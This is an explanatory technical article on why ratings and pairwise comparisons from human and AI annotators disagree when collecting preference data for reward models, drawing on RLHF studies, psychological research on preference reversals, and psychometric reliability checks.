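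The same procedure makes it hard to interpret the 45.5% of equally rated pairs in which annotators still preferred one answer. Annotators had no option to call a pair equally good. Suppose they all find two answers equally good and pick one at random as "slightly better". Three annotators would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time, which would count as a consistent preference. Among five annotators, at least three must pick the same answer, so keeping the three most similar labels would always produce a preference. Some of the 45.5% probably reflects real differences too small to show up on a five-point form, but some could be chance.

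### AI raters

Many developers now use language models as raters. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of about 42,000 pairs, and GPT-4's in 50% of a smaller sample. The researchers ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and counted the pair as equal if the verdict changed, so an AI rater's "equal" can mean that it picked whichever answer came first. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 24% to 45% of verdicts when language models judged how relevant passages were to a search.

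*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 10,800 pairs. Scores and comparisons disagreed in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o, counting ties as Bansal and colleagues did. For a small model trained to reason through problems, the figure was 58.8%. The lower figures may partly reflect easier pairs, because the researchers balanced their data across all score levels, while most answers in the 2023 study had similar, fairly high ratings.

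The researchers then replaced the five-point score with an average over a 100-point scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each score. The disagreement fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o, so the coarse scores evidently caused part of it. The rest could be noise, or the two formats could be measuring different qualities.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found evidence that ratings and comparisons can measure different quantities. They took pairs of answers that a model had already judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without trying to improve its substance. Across four models, this reversed about 35% of the verdicts from comparisons but only 9% of those from separate scores. Another test used pairs in which a program had confirmed that both answers followed all their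 formatting instructions. The models gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though ties were allowed.

Style apparently affects a model's judgment more when the model sees two answers side by side. But scores may also be less sensitive to any change, including real improvements, and this may explain part of the difference between 35% and 9%.

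### Preference reversals in people

Psychologists have known since around 1970 that the way people are asked can reverse what they prefer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets in which one was more likely to win and the other had a larger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

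- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50.

The bets are worth nearly the same on average, $3.85 and $3.93. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one when they later priced each bet separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward, usually not far enough, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. The size of the prize therefore affects prices more than choices.

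Random mistakes alone would not explain why people favour large prizes when they price bets and good odds when they choose between them. The two psychologists had also found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds. So a reversal between prices and choices doesn't mean that every kind of rating will conflict with comparisons.

A second line of research varies whether people see the options together or one at a time. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call these joint and separate evaluation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. The best-known example, described in Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), compares a dictionary that has 20,000 entries and a torn cover with one that has 10,000 entries and looks new. Hsee (1996) found that people who saw both would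 pay more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one would pay more for the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, while a torn cover is easy to notice in either case.

In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so the preference makes little sense, and it disappeared when people saw both sets. Hsee concluded that people who judge options separately often rely on what is easy to evaluate instead of what is important.

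The same could happen when an annotator rates an answer about the side effects of a drug. A spelling mistake is obvious, but a missing side effect is easy to overlook unless another answer lists it. Here comparisons would reflect the answer's usefulness better than ratings. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, however, superficial style influenced comparisons more than ratings, so it isn't safe to treat either format as the standard for correcting the other.

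Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, in which annotators saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, even though annotators used the same scale both times. This fits Hsee's distinction between joint and separate evaluation. But the experiment didn't measure how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree with each other, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from seeing the answers together.

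### Evaluating a model in the format that trained it

If two formats reward different qualities, a reward model trained on one should do best when people judge its choices in that same format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 drafts for 553 new prompts. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over picking a draft at random.

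| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers and trailed by 0.7 points when they rated them. With 553 prompts, each share of wins has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is moderately strong evidence of a real difference, but the deficit could easily be chance. On a cautious reading, its advantage appeared in only one of the two formats. Ratings also produce more ties, which count as half a win and shrink the measured gains. Even so, a developer who tested only with comparisons would have been confident of an improvement that ratings did not confirm.

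### Judging results or judging decisions

In tasks with several steps, people comparing clips may be judging the decisions in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed this in the 2022 study that introduced the safe and risky actions, whereas the usual response model assumes that people add up the rewards. They measure the quality of the decisions by regret, the total amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best available actions in long-run value. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both add up to −2, but most people would prefer the first.

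The criterion an annotator uses can reverse which clip they usually prefer. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares two one-step clips, one of picking up a cup (reward 1) and one of fetching the tray (reward 0, long-run value 2.7). If they add up rewards, they pick the cup clip 73.1% of the time. If they judge by regret, they pick the tray clip 84.6% of the time, because fetching the tray has zero regret and picking up the cup has a regret of 1.7.

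An owner with β = 1 also fetches the tray this often in demonstrations, because comparisons and demonstrations both depend on long-run value. If the owner instead rated what the robot achieved in each clip, the cup would come first. The ratings would then measure a different quantity, and no change of unit or zero could reconcile them with the comparisons and demonstrations.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had learned the rewards of a delivery game as amounts of money. They fitted a scale factor for each model on part of the data and predicted the rest. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person actually made.

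Regret fitted people's preferences better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. More convincing evidence comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. Among these, people tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle in a better position, which summed reward can't explain.

The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance. Their predictions are also largely the same for single answers to a prompt, so regret isn't a reason to distrust most current comparison data for language models. The difference would matter if annotators compared excerpts from long conversations or from the work of AI agents.

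### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

People who rate a system while it learns may also respond to how much it has improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain tiles. The dog at first behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the participant, but on its third run it always took the same safe but slow route. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and the first step of that run averaged 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after tolerable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

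MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback measures an action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the value of what the system currently tends to do. This explains why the same step could earn praise or criticism. The detailed results fit less well. On this account, a tolerable step by a dog that was already behaving tolerably should be rated about 0, and the lowest ratings should follow good behaviour. However, the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

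For single answers, an advantage is the reward minus the average reward of the model's current answers. When the model averages 0.5, answer C, with a reward of 2, would be rated 1.5. Later, when the model averages 4, answer D, with a reward of 5, would be rated 1. Pooling the two ratings would put C above D, even though D has the higher reward. Within a batch, D is always 3 above C, so a developer can fix this by giving each batch of ratings its own zero, provided that some answers appear in more than one batch.

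That remedy can fail in longer tasks because an action's value depends on what the system will do next. Before the robot learns to clear a table with the tray, fetching the tray is worth 0 and picking up a cup is worth 1. Once it has learned, fetching the tray is worth 2.7. This reverses the order of the two actions, which shifting the zero can't correct.

### Testing for a shared quantity

Before comparing two sources, a developer needs to know how consistent each one is with itself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports large inconsistencies in two datasets of human ratings. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a dataset about harmful requests, annotators sometimes saw two versions of a request that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of these cases, their ratings of the two versions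 differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Psychometrics has a standard correction for such noise. A measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. If the errors in two measurements are independent, the highest correlation we can expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and comparison scores have 0.7, the two would correlate at about √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.65 even if they measured the same quantity. An observed correlation of 0.62 would therefore be consistent with their measuring the same quantity, but 0.35 would suggest that much of what they measure is different.

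A stronger test is to predict one source from the other. The developer fits a conversion from ratings to comparisons on half of the items that people judged both ways, then uses it to predict the comparisons for the other half. The benchmark is how well other people's comparisons of the same pairs predict those comparisons. Suppose guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and other people's comparisons give 0.52. If the converted ratings give 0.53, they're nearly as informative as more comparisons would be. If they give 0.65, either the conversion has the wrong shape or the sources measure different things. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line would help to show which.

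The developer can then look for a feature that explains the failure. In the example with answers X and Y, the quantity behind the comparisons, c + p, equals the rating plus 0.75c. Adding completeness to the conversion would therefore correct the predictions and show that raters underweight it. This works only if the test includes answers that are complete but unpolished, or polished but incomplete.

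The size of the gap between two answers can also help distinguish noise from a difference in what people value. Noise should rarely reverse a verdict when one answer is much better, but a difference in values can. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) looked for this pattern in AI raters, using school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. Most of the raters' inconsistent verdicts were on pairs that the teachers ranked close together. Every AI rater was also inconsistent on some pairs ranked far apart, which the paper attributes to a different concept of what makes a text easy.

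To isolate the effect of the format, a study should have the same people use both formats, in random order and far enough apart that they don't remember their earlier answers. Participants in the 2023 study used only one format each, and HelpSteer2-Preference annotators used both within minutes, so neither dataset meets these conditions.

Passing all of these tests doesn't show that the shared quantity is the intended one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so repeating the questions won't reveal the difference. They recommend asking annotators in interviews how they understand the criteria, and checking whether particular items work differently in different groups.

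### What to do when the sources differ

One response is to change how people give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to calculate either the summed reward or the regret of a clip. The trained people's comparisons then followed that quantity more closely than untrained people's did. When the trained people moved to a new game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect, possibly because calculating regret was too tiring. Rewording the question was easier but worked only in some settings. For ratings, a developer could show each answer next to a reference answer, so that annotators notice what is missing.

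Another option is to remove unreliable feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or downweighting responses from people without a stable opinion, and rewriting questions that people misunderstand. In the dataset about harmful requests, removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating by about 13 points and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The filter may not have removed the right people. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly have selected strict annotators instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

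If the difference is systematic and the developer knows its form, they can include it in a response model. They can model comparisons as depending on regret, give each batch of ratings its own zero, or add a term for completeness to the rating model. Each of these methods keeps a single reward and describes how a source of data departs from it.

When we don't know how the quantities differ, it is safer to keep a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and decide which one the system should follow. Averaging the models would make that decision less visible, because it would depend on the weight given to each model. Statistical fit can't show which model to follow, because each may predict its own kind of feedback perfectly.

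The way people will use the answers doesn't reliably show whether to trust ratings or comparisons. Most users see one answer at a time, as raters do, but someone who owns the larger of two dictionaries benefits from its extra entries without ever seeing the smaller one. Evidence from outside both formats helps, such as whether an answer's facts are correct or its code runs. Tripathi and colleagues had a program check answers against the instructions, so they could tell that comparisons favoring one of two equally good answers were wrong.
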